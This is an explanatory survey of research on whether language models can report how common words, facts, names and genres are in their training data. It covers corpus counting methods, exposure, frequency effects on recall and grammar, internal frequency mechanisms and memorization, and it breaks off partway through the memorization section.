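# Can language models report how common things are in their training data?

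## What is being counted, and what would count as a report

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the program predicts a very large collection of writing well. A common word appears billions of times in that collection, while the name of a small village appears once or not at all. These differences in frequency affect what the model predicts and what it can recall. A separate question is whether the model can report them when asked, for example, how often a name occurred in its training text. The answer affects how much weight people should give to a model's statements about itself.

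Checking such an answer requires a true value to compare it with. This value is hard to establish because "how often" has several reasonable meanings that give different numbers.

### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. During pretraining, it reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability, and repeats this across the pretraining corpus. Loss measures how well the model predicted the text, and it is lower when the text is more predictable. If a model gave probability 1/2 to one token in the text and 1/8 to the next, the loss on the pair is the average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities, −0.69 and −2.08, with the sign reversed,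 which is 1.39.

Older language models predicted text purely from counts. An n-gram model estimates the chance that "College" follows "Trinity" by dividing the number of times "Trinity College" appears in its corpus by the number of times "Trinity" does. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) applied this method to modern corpora, using as much of the preceding context as had a match in the corpus. For 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, the ratio of counts alone gave the actual next token a probability above one half. Counting and prediction are therefore closely related. However, a neural language model does not store a table of counts. Its parameters are a compressed product of all its training text, and how much information about the original counts they retain is an open question.

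After pretraining, the model is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully describes an open model family trained in the usual sequence. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage adds 100 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code and question-answering, and a further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training then uses example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. People usually question the resulting instruction-tuned model, but nearly all the available counts are of the pretraining corpus.

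### Units of counting

Suppose a corpus holds two documents. The first reads, "Paris is the capital of France. Tourists call it the City of Light." The second reads, "She left Paris in May. France was already hot." How common is Paris in this corpus, and how common is the fact that Paris is the capital of France?

| Item | Counting rule | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Paris" | exact string | 2 |
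| The city | "Paris" or "City of Light" | 3 |
| The city | documents that mention it | 2 |
| The fact | both names in one sentence | 1 |
| The fact | both names in one document | 2 |
| The fact | the exact sentence "The capital of France is Paris" | 0 |

None of these answers is wrong. (A reader would also notice that "it" in the first document refers to the city, a mention that no list of names catches.)

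Researchers use versions of all these rules. For a string, the main choice is length. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) extended passages from novels word by word and counted how often each version appeared in the corpus. Most counts stayed steady up to forty words, but some fell sharply past twenty-five as copies began to differ in formatting. A 140-word paragraph typically had a count of zero, although the corpus held many copies of the book. Nik Khah settled on sentences of 10 to 16 words.

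Counting mentions of an entity, such as a person or a company, requires a list of its aliases. If the list is too short, the count misses some mentions, but adding too many aliases makes it include text about other things. For example, Wikidata, the public database behind many such lists, gives "us" as an alias of the United States of America. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) therefore used another language model to filter out every alias that commonly refers to something else.

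Facts are harder to count, because the same fact can be worded in any number of ways. The usual workaround is to count how often the two names in a fact appear together. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counts a fact whenever both names, or their aliases, appear in the same sentence. A sentence containing "Boeing 747" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes" therefore counts as one occurrence of the fact that Boeing Commercial Airplanes manufactures the 747, even if the sentence doesn't say so. A wider window produces more of these false matches. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared counts from whole documents with counts from the fixed-length sequences that the model trains on. The two agreed closely, with a best-fit slope of 0.94, though whole documents gave somewhat too many.

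The natural way to measure how common a genre is is by its share of the corpus, but the ranking of genres can depend on whether we count tokens or documents. In the pretraining mix for Olmo 3, academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the tokens and program code 6.9%. But based on the document totals from Ettinger and colleagues, code makes up about 13.6% of the documents and the PDFs only about 2.2%, because a paper is much longer than a typical code file. A model that ranks code above academic writing is therefore correct only if we count documents.

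### How researchers get the counts

All of this requires access to the corpus, which most developers keep private. The evidence therefore comes from a few open families, mainly OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a curated English corpus. The first OLMo models used Dolma, OLMo 2 used OLMo-mix-1124, and Olmo 3 uses a successor to Dolma. According to *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 give complete access to the data for pretraining, midtraining and post-training. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters. Findings about them may not hold for the much stronger commercial models, and nobody outside the companies can check.

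Scanning trillions of tokens for each query would be impractical, so the infini-gram engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. If the corpus were just the word "banana", the sorted endings would be a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The second and third entries start with "ana", so its count is two. Matching entries are always next to each other, so the engine only has to find the first and last, and the work grows with the logarithm of the corpus size. Liu and colleagues report an average of under 20 milliseconds per count on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. They indexed Dolma and the Pile, among others, and a public index now covers OLMo-mix-1124 as well.

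*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives up some speed to save space. Its compressed index is 44% of the size of the text, whereas a plain suffix array is several times the size of the text. The indexed text totals 46 terabytes, including the Pile and the filtered web crawl that supplies about 95% of OLMo-mix-1124. The index also uses raw bytes instead of tokens. A tokenizer can split the same letters differently depending on the text next to them, and a token index then treats the results as different strings. Indexing bytes avoids this problem.

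*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit with two parts: a search engine that finds the documents containing a given word or combination of words, and a routine that computes statistics over an entire corpus, such as document lengths, web domains and duplicates. The toolkit is the natural choice for counting documents that mention two particular names together. Its counts of the most common long phrases are approximate, because the program stores short codes in place of the phrases and two phrases occasionally share a code.

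An index of the whole corpus doesn't show when a text appeared in training. To find that out, researchers go through the training batches, the groups of sequences that the model processes at each step. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released 154 snapshots of every model in the suite, along with software that reconstructs each batch. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, used this to compute cumulative word counts at each snapshot. Merullo and colleagues did the equivalent for OLMo, searching about two trillion tokens for about ten thousand names, which took 900 processors about a day.

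### From corpus count to exposure

A count in a corpus differs from exposure, the number of times the item occurred in the text that a given model trained on. Nik Khah describes the exact-match count as a minimum, because a reprint with a curly quotation mark or a shifted line break is a different string and is not counted. A count of zero can also mean that the index is down or received a malformed query, so Nik Khah begins every batch of queries with a phrase certain to be present, the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, and discards the batch if that query returns nothing. To guard against near-copies, Shi and colleagues accept a text as unseen only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token stretches occur anywhere in the training data.

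A corpus count can also be higher than a model's exposure, because the model may not have trained on the whole corpus. The Pile has 334 billion tokens by Pythia's tokenizer, but the Pythia models stopped at 300 billion. They did not train on roughly a tenth of the standard Pile, so a sentence that appears once in the corpus may have an exposure of zero. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge anyone studying the effect of the data to count from the reconstructed batches.

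More often, a model sees a text more times than it appears in the corpus, because training repeats the data. OLMo-mix-1124 holds about 3.9 trillion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters went through that much text once, while the 13-billion model trained on 5 trillion tokens and the 32-billion model on 6.06 trillion. A count of 100 in the corpus therefore corresponds to about 100, 128 and 155 exposures, respectively. One version of Pythia was trained for about one and a half passes over a deduplicated Pile of 207 billion tokens. The second pass does not repeat the first exactly, because training software packs documents end to end into sequences of fixed length. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences,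 so a sentence may fall across a boundary on one pass and not on the other.

After deduplication, how often a text appears in the corpus no longer reflects how often it appeared on the web. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 38.7 billion filtered web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and a last step, aimed mainly at repeated passages within documents, left 9.7 billion. A press release copied by a thousand sites might appear only once in the result. The developers then repeated some documents on purpose. In their published example, they drop the lowest 40% of documents by estimated quality and repeat the top 5% seven times. Between the collected pool and the final mix, code also grew from 137 to 409 billion tokens and mathematical web pages from 34 to 152 billion, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks shrank from 3.7 to 2.5 billion.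 Searching the pool instead of the mix would therefore understate the model's exposure to a mathematical phrase by a factor of four or more and overstate its exposure to an encyclopedic one.

Later training stages add exposures that a pretraining index does not include. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the developers ran the midtraining stage three times in parallel, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the three sets of parameters. There is no agreed rule for whether a sentence in that data counts as one exposure or three. In reinforcement learning, the model trains partly on its own output, which no index contains.

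Most of these corrections multiply a count by something between one and seven, while the items that researchers compare often differ by factors of a thousand or more. Errors of this size are tolerable in a study of whether a model can tell common things from rare ones, but not in one that requires actual numbers or depends on the difference between a count of zero and a count of one.

### Exposure, fame and the world

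Exposure depends on one model's training data, while fame depends on people and is commonly estimated from Wikipedia pageviews. Mozafari and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.76 between exposure and pageviews across entities from both ends of the scale, but only about 0.10 among the rare ones. For ordinary words, exposure and general frequency overlap even more. Momen and Zarrieß compared the improbability that Pythia models assign to words in context with the words' frequency in the Pile and in general English. Across the eight fully trained model sizes, the correlations reached at most 0.61 and 0.57, respectively. Early in the smallest model's training they peaked at 0.95 and 0.89, but the gap between them was again too small to support much of an argument.

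How often something happens is a third quantity, and text is a poor guide to it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme called the gap between events and their descriptions "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" outnumbers "was on time" by fifteen to one. Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" occur 18.5 million times, and the same phrases with "spleen" occur 47,000 times, though nearly everyone has a spleen. Mentions of plane crashes outnumber mentions of motorcycle crashes by more than two to one, but in the United States in 2006 there were about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes.

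Gordon and Van Durme trace this partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and partly to what people find interesting. For example, people rarely write "the man with two legs". Similarly, *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that objects with one typical colour appear with a colour word less often than objects that come in several. The bias also varies by genre, since sports pages and encyclopedias leave out different things.

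Models inherit some of this bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes that they overcome it only to some extent. Earlier work had found that smaller models amplify the bias, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones avoided certain forms of it. This improves models' common sense but complicates the study of frequency reports, because a model that has learned what the world is like despite the text may answer a question about the text with a fact about the world. Asked whether "breathed" or "murdered" was more common in its training data, it could pick "breathed" because people breathe all the time.

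The right answer would not settle much either, because reporting bias is a published topic with stock examples. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) again uses breathing as the event too obvious to mention. A model trained on such papers could infer the answer "murdered" without any record of how often words appeared in its training data.

### Four claims

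"The model knows how common this is" can therefore mean at least four things, and people regularly treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that exposure affects the model, meaning its behaviour on an item would have been different if the item had occurred more or less often. This is frequency sensitivity, and it requires no knowledge of frequency in any ordinary sense, just as walkers can wear a path that contains no record of how many there were.

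A stronger claim is that the model carries a measurable trace, such as its loss on a sentence or its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), from which an outsider could estimate roughly how often the item occurred. Sensitivity to frequency does not guarantee that such an estimate is possible. If fame, simple wording and exposure all lower the loss, an outsider cannot tell from a low loss which of them was responsible.

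Another claim is that the model's own frequency reports match its exposure. A report here is a stated number, ranking, or choice between two items. A trace can exist without accurate reports, because next-token prediction doesn't require a model to put what its parameters encode into words. Reports can also be accurate without a trace, since anyone who reads English can say that "eye" is more common than "spleen" and be right about nearly every large corpus without having seen any of them.

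Because of that last possibility, the claim of privileged access needs its own test. It holds only if the model's reports draw on information about its own training that an outsider with the same public knowledge lacks. The outsider could be a person, but a second model of similar ability trained on a different corpus is better. If the second model estimates the first model's exposures as well as the first model does, general knowledge is enough to explain the reports. The informative items are those for which general knowledge gives the wrong answer, such as obscure names that one corpus happens to repeat. Such items do exist. Nik Khah found that OLMo-mix and the Pile barely agree on how often sentences from the same novels occur.

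### Measures of agreement

Studies of these claims mostly express their results in three statistics.

Rank correlation compares two orderings. Suppose four words have true counts of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, and a model estimates 500, 600, 20 and 5. The model has swapped the top two and ordered the others correctly. Spearman's formula takes the differences in rank (1, 1, 0, 0), squares and adds them to get 2, and computes 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8. If every estimate were a thousand times larger, the result would still be 0.8. Estimates can therefore be far from the true counts and still have a high rank correlation, which is easier to reach when the true counts span a wide range.

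AUC measures how well a score separates two groups. If two sentences from the training data have losses of 2.0 and 3.0, and two from elsewhere have losses of 2.5 and 3.5, there are four ways to pair a training sentence with an outside one. The training sentence has the lower loss in three of those pairs (the exception is 3.0 against 2.5), so using lower loss to identify training sentences gives an AUC of 0.75. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods for detecting training text on OLMo 2, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68.

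Total-variation distance suits genres, where both the truth and the report are sets of shares. The Olmo 3 mix is roughly 76% general web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code and 3% everything else. Suppose a model reports 60%, 15%, 15% and 10%. The gaps are 16, 1, 8 and 7 points, which add up to 32. The distance is half of that, 0.16, meaning that 16% of the total would have to move between genres for the two to agree. The distance also depends on how the genres are defined. Most of "everything else" in this mix is mathematical web pages, and counting that whole category as general web pages would reduce the distance to 0.09 for the same answer.

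## How frequency shapes what models predict and recall

Frequency affects a language model through the training loss. The loss on a text is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in which words follow one another, so a model that predicts well must have learned those proportions in some form. A small example shows which information about frequency the model keeps and which it loses.

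### From loss to conditional frequency

Suppose the phrase "The capital of Kazakhstan is" occurs 100 times in a corpus. "Astana" comes next 90 times, and "Almaty", the capital until 1997, comes next 10 times. (Treat each name as a single token.) Let p be the probability that the model gives "Astana" after this phrase. Any probability on a third word is wasted, because moving it to the two names would lower the loss, so "Almaty" gets 1 − p. The average loss at this position is then

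L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p).

An even split, p = 0.5, gives a loss of 0.69. A nearly certain prediction, p = 0.99, gives 0.47, because each of the ten cases of "Almaty" then has a loss of 4.6. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which means 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), so p = 0.9 and the loss is 0.33. It cannot go lower because the phrase alone does not determine which name comes next.

Training reaches this point in small steps. Each time "Astana" follows the phrase, training raises the model's score for "Astana" in proportion to 1 − p, and each time "Almaty" follows, it lowers that score in proportion to p. At p = 0.9, 90 upward steps of size 0.1 cancel 10 downward steps of size 0.9. For any number of possible next words, the best probability for each is its count after the phrase divided by the count of the phrase, which is the ratio an n-gram model computes directly.

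The best value of p doesn't depend on the total number of occurrences. It would still be 0.9 if the two names had followed the phrase 9 times and once, or 90 million and 10 million times. A perfectly fitted model therefore has the ratio, but nobody could tell from the ratio whether the phrase occurred ten times or a hundred million times.

Real models cannot fit every context separately, because most long contexts occur only once and all contexts share the same parameters. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities the models gave to words in ordinary sentences with the words' overall frequency and with n-gram probabilities for sequences of up to five words. Early in training, the models' probabilities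 followed overall word frequency. They then moved towards the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on up to five.

At the peak of the first phase, word frequency, five-word statistics and similarity of meaning between word and context together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log probabilities. This share later fell but stayed above half even for the largest models. The models also kept giving common words more probability than the five-word statistics implied.

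Michaelov and colleagues also found that the fit hardly changed when they took the counts from a corpus that the model had not trained on. Like the overlap that Momen and Zarrieß found, this makes sensitivity to word frequency poor evidence that a model carries information about its own training corpus in particular.

### Why a probable word need not be a common one

A model's probability for a word in a given context doesn't measure how common the word is overall. Suppose "Vaduz" occurs 10 times in a corpus, always after "The capital of Liechtenstein is", and nothing else ever follows that phrase. The best probability for "Vaduz" after that phrase is 1. Suppose "time" occurs 2,000 times in the same corpus, in contexts where many other words would fit, and is the next word 2% of the time in each. Its best probability in those contexts is 0.02. "Vaduz" therefore gets a probability 50 times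 as high, although "time" is 200 times as common.

Recovering the count of a word from its probabilities requires a sum over all contexts:

count(word) = Σ count(context) × P(word | context).

For "time", the contexts occur 100,000 times in total, and 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000. But calculating the sum requires the count of every context, which the best-fitting probabilities don't include.

Scoring a whole string does not solve the problem. With no preceding text, the product of the token probabilities estimates how often a text begins with that string, and it shrinks with every token added. Averaging per token removes the penalty for length but favours strings whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. After "United Arab", the word "Emirates" is nearly certain, which raises the average for the whole name. A run of numbers such as "48,171, 48,172, 48,173, 48,174" may not occur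 in the corpus at all, but each number after the first two is easy to predict.

Across many names, these distortions partly average out. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) computed the average log probability per token that 22 open models gave to entity names, without any surrounding question, and compared it with Wikipedia pageviews. The rank correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, with a reported mean of 0.70 (the 22 listed values average 0.67). It tended to rise with model size, from 0.51 at half a billion parameters to 0.85 at 32 billion in the Qwen2.5 family. But pageviews measure fame, and this comparison used no corpus counts, so it does not show how closely log probability reflects how often a name appeared in the training data.

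### Recall of facts

If only ratios mattered, a model would recall a fact equally well after 10 exposures and after 10,000. In practice the total matters a great deal, because each exposure moves the parameters only a little and training on other text moves them back. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into pretraining and tracked their probabilities. Each occurrence gave a small boost, which faded unless the fact came up again. (For similar reasons, repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a passage word for word.)

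Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration using arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often each number occurs in its training corpus, the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model multiplied correctly 35.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number in the problem was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. For addition, which the model mostly got right, the gap was 16.8 points.

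Even the "rare" numbers in this test had occurred millions of times, so a shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain the gap. Part of it may arise because common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Current models handle such problems easily, so the size of the gap is now mainly of historical interest.

The effect is more directly visible in how models recall facts about the world. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. For each fact, the study counted the documents that mention both names in it. English recall reached about 80% after 50,000 training steps (roughly 209 billion tokens) and barely improved after that. Recall was only weakly linked to frequency in the first 10,000 steps. By 30,000 steps,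 the linear correlation between the logarithm of the count and the chance of recall had reached 0.95, and at 400,000 steps it was 0.93.

Such high correlations relate frequency to a rate of recall, which hides differences between individual facts. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict which individual facts the model would recall, by checking whether each fact's document count reached a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the most accurate predictions in each language. In English, it was 108 documents, and the predictions were right for 82% of facts. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been nearly as accurate. In Spanish and French, the predictions were right for only 60% and 64% of facts.

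One reason is that the model can transfer facts between languages. In Catalan, it recalled 384 facts whose counts fell below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English text, where the same facts were common, and mostly for relations that involve named entities. A fact's count in one language can therefore greatly understate how often it appeared in the training data as a whole.

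### How many exposures a fact needs

Christoph and colleagues trained eight small models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia to measure the effect of each additional occurrence of a fact. They tested each fact by completing a sentence with different answers and checking whether the model found the true version most probable. The models were right on 26% to 33% of the facts that occurred fewer than 1,024 times and on 79% to 89% of the others. Larger models did better on the rare facts but not consistently on the common ones.

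They also fitted a curve to the results. With their estimated constants, the chance of a correct answer after x occurrences is

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α,

where α describes how efficiently a model learns and ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. At x = 0 the formula gives 12%, which covers guesses and facts that the model can infer from others. Once x is large, each tenfold increase cuts the error rate by about 18% for the least efficient model and 24% for the most efficient. On this curve, there is no number of exposures at which a fact switches from unknown to known.

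The curve underestimates accuracy on common facts, which made up only about 3% of the test. For the most efficient model, it predicts 62% accuracy at 1,000 occurrences, but the model's measured accuracy on facts that occurred more than 1,024 times was 85%.

Researchers can avoid the false matches in such counts by inserting invented facts into the training data a known number of times. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a test of this kind on models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper suggests that studies of natural text may find slower learning because they overcount how often facts appear.

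Whether a model can produce a fact on request depends on more than how often the fact appears in its training data. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), 300 test facts appeared in training only as plain statements. When all the other facts were plain statements too, the model produced none of the test facts in response to a prompt in the form of a list. When the training text presented 5% of the facts, none of them test facts, as requests and answers, the model produced 38% of the test facts. At 20%, it produced 74%. The requests and answers contained no information about the test facts, so the model must have learned from them how to retrieve facts it had already stored.

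A related limit appears in fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of new text). According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), training eight times as long on one repeated statement did not help a 4-billion-parameter model apply the fact or combine it with others. Training on 24 differently worded examples worked better. Failure to recall a fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact was rare, since it may have been common in a form that does not match the question.

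### Famous wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions can separate an answer's popularity from its correctness. Abdallah and colleagues built 12,210 questions in several versions, keeping the correct answer but changing the wrong ones, and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia pageviews. In one version, all three wrong answers are more popular than the right one. In another, all three are less popular, except that questions with too few such answers available kept their randomly chosen wrong answers.

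Their most dramatic figure is a correlation of −0.86 between being right and choosing a famous option, averaged over 22 models on one set of questions. It is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from the version with famous wrong answers. The right answer there is always the least famous option, so every mistake selects a more famous one, and even random guessing would produce a strongly negative correlation.

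Accuracy is more informative. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the same set of questions.

| Model | Random wrong answers | More famous wrong answers | Less famous wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

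For the three small open models, famous wrong answers did not lower accuracy overall. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names fit the question so poorly that they are easy to rule out, which could hide a bias towards famous names. For the two commercial models, famous wrong answers lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points compared with random ones.

The pattern of mistakes also points to a real preference for famous answers. When the wrong answers were famous, Llama-3-8B got 54.5% of the questions wrong. It chose one of the two most famous wrong answers on 51.7% of all questions, compared with about 36% if it had spread its mistakes evenly across all three. The preference looks weaker in a version where the right choice is "None of the above" and the wrong choices are one famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the right answer 11%, which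 leaves an average of about 27% for each obscure name.

This preference complicates any test that asks a model which of two names is more common. A model that tends to pick the more famous name whatever the question would often be right without assessing frequency. Asking which name is rarer would help to detect this bias.

### Where frequency matters less

The effect of exposure varies with the task. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, collected pairs of related phrases from the questions and answers of three tests. For each pair, they divided the number of times both phrases appeared in the same Pile document by the count of the question phrase. They then compared this ratio with the probability that Pythia models gave to the answer phrase. The match was closest on trivia questions, weaker on MMLU, a broad exam that includes reasoning problems,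 and not statistically significant in translation. It was closer for larger models only on trivia.

Yet accuracy rose on all three tests when the corpus contained more related pairs, at least for the larger models. Wang and colleagues point out that more relevant text can also help a model generalise, so better performance on common material could reflect very different uses of the training data.

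The separation is clearest in grammar. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" and "This taxonomy alters this dealerships". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The test covers 67 grammatical patterns, each with common, rare and very rare words. A typical content word in the common group occurs about 11 times per million words of general English, and one in the very rare group occurs about once per 14 million.

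The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from sentences with the most common words to those with the rarest, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points across seven base models. A rare word lowers the log probability of both sentences in a pair by a similar amount, so most of the penalty cancels when the test compares them.

The average drop was small, but some drops were large. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, and accuracy fell by 15 points on one type of passive sentence. To judge these sentences, a model needs to know about the particular verb, for example that "readjust" can take an object while "flounce" normally cannot. Accuracy mostly held steady or improved on patterns that depend on visible endings, such as subject-verb agreement. Some of the decline reflects the difficulty of the sentences themselves. On a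 sample of the patterns where models declined, native speakers who gave an answer were right 98% of the time with common words and 88% with very rare ones.

The result for agreement fits older work. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested how well three early models handled hundreds of nouns in subject–verb agreement and with pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves". Some nouns did consistently better than others, even across models, but frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation. Nouns that occurred about 100 times did as well as nouns that occurred a million times. The models could also learn the grammar of an invented noun from a handful of sentences. Once a few examples are enough, further exposure doesn't change this kind of performance, so nobody could use the performance to estimate how often a noun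 occurred.

### Where a network stores token frequency

Researchers have located some of the information about single-token frequency inside the network. At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state. The final step compares the hidden state with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. If the context carried no information, the loss would be lowest when each token's probability equalled its share of the corpus. Each score would then be the logarithm of the token's frequency plus a constant.

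A model can store this default in a fixed vector that it adds to every hidden state just before the comparison. The vector therefore raises or lowers a given token's score by the same amount in every context. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues examined this vector in BERT and GPT-2, two early model families, in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023). In the smallest GPT-2, the amount the vector adds to each word's score had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency in the corpus.

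Removing the vector made the model's average predictions much flatter, giving rare words more probability and common words less. The KL divergence between these predictions and actual word frequencies, a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions, rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so those models must represent most of their word-frequency information elsewhere.

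The stored frequencies also change with later training. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the vector's correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with word frequency in the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

A second mechanism depends on context. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state with a strength that varies by position. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they found neurons in the last layer that shift every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons help regulate confidence by moving the model's predictions closer to overall token frequencies when the context gives little guidance.

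One of these neurons lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, which brings the model's predictions closer to the true token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues explain that this happens because the model, on average, favours common tokens more than their frequency warrants. Michaelov and colleagues saw a similar excess in models' outputs, which gave extra probability to common words.

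Both mechanisms hold one value per token. A long name usually spans several tokens, and a fact can be worded in many ways, so token frequencies alone cannot show how often either appears. The evidence for both mechanisms comes from models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

Even for single tokens, a model that stores frequency cannot necessarily report it. Suppose someone asks GPT-2 whether "time" or "spleen" is the more common word. The fixed vector makes "time" slightly more probable as the next word of the answer, but it does the same in a recipe or a poem, and would do so even if the model could not answer the question. To answer, the network has to use the frequencies of the two words in the question to choose between them. The fixed vector cannot contribute to that computation, because the model adds it only after the last layer. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found almost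 no trace of the vector's direction in the hidden states just before it is added. The stored word vectors are a more promising source, since they also reflect frequency and GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent its input. The frequency information is therefore present when the model starts to process the question, whether or not the model uses it to answer.

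## What memorized text reveals about the number of copies

It can be easier to tell whether a model was trained on a passage than on a single word. If the model continues the passage word for word, or gives it an unusually low loss, the passage may well have been in its training data. Researchers have studied both signs for years because they matter for privacy and copyright. The question here is whether an outsider can also use them to tell how many copies there were.

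### Memorization and repetition

To test whether a model has memorized a passage from its training data, a researcher gives it the first part of the passage and lets it continue with the most probable token at every step. The model has memorized the passage if its output matches the true continuation exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give the example of a corpus that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If a model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", it has memorized the number, given four words of context.

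They ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They grouped passages by number of copies, from two to about 900, and counted a passage as reproduced if the model's output matched 50 tokens of it. The share of passages reproduced rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. It also rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Longer prompts increased it too, and the largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

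A model can complete some of these passages without having memorized them. GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web text, completed about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

*FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result in research on memorization. Later work has shown that whether a model memorizes a particular passage also depends on the passage's complexity and its overlap with other text. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, measured complexity by how far a file-compression program could shrink a passage, and found that models memorized simple passages after fewer copies. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*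 (2026) found that, among passages a Pythia model had learned in a similar way during fine-tuning, the memorized ones usually shared many more short phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data.

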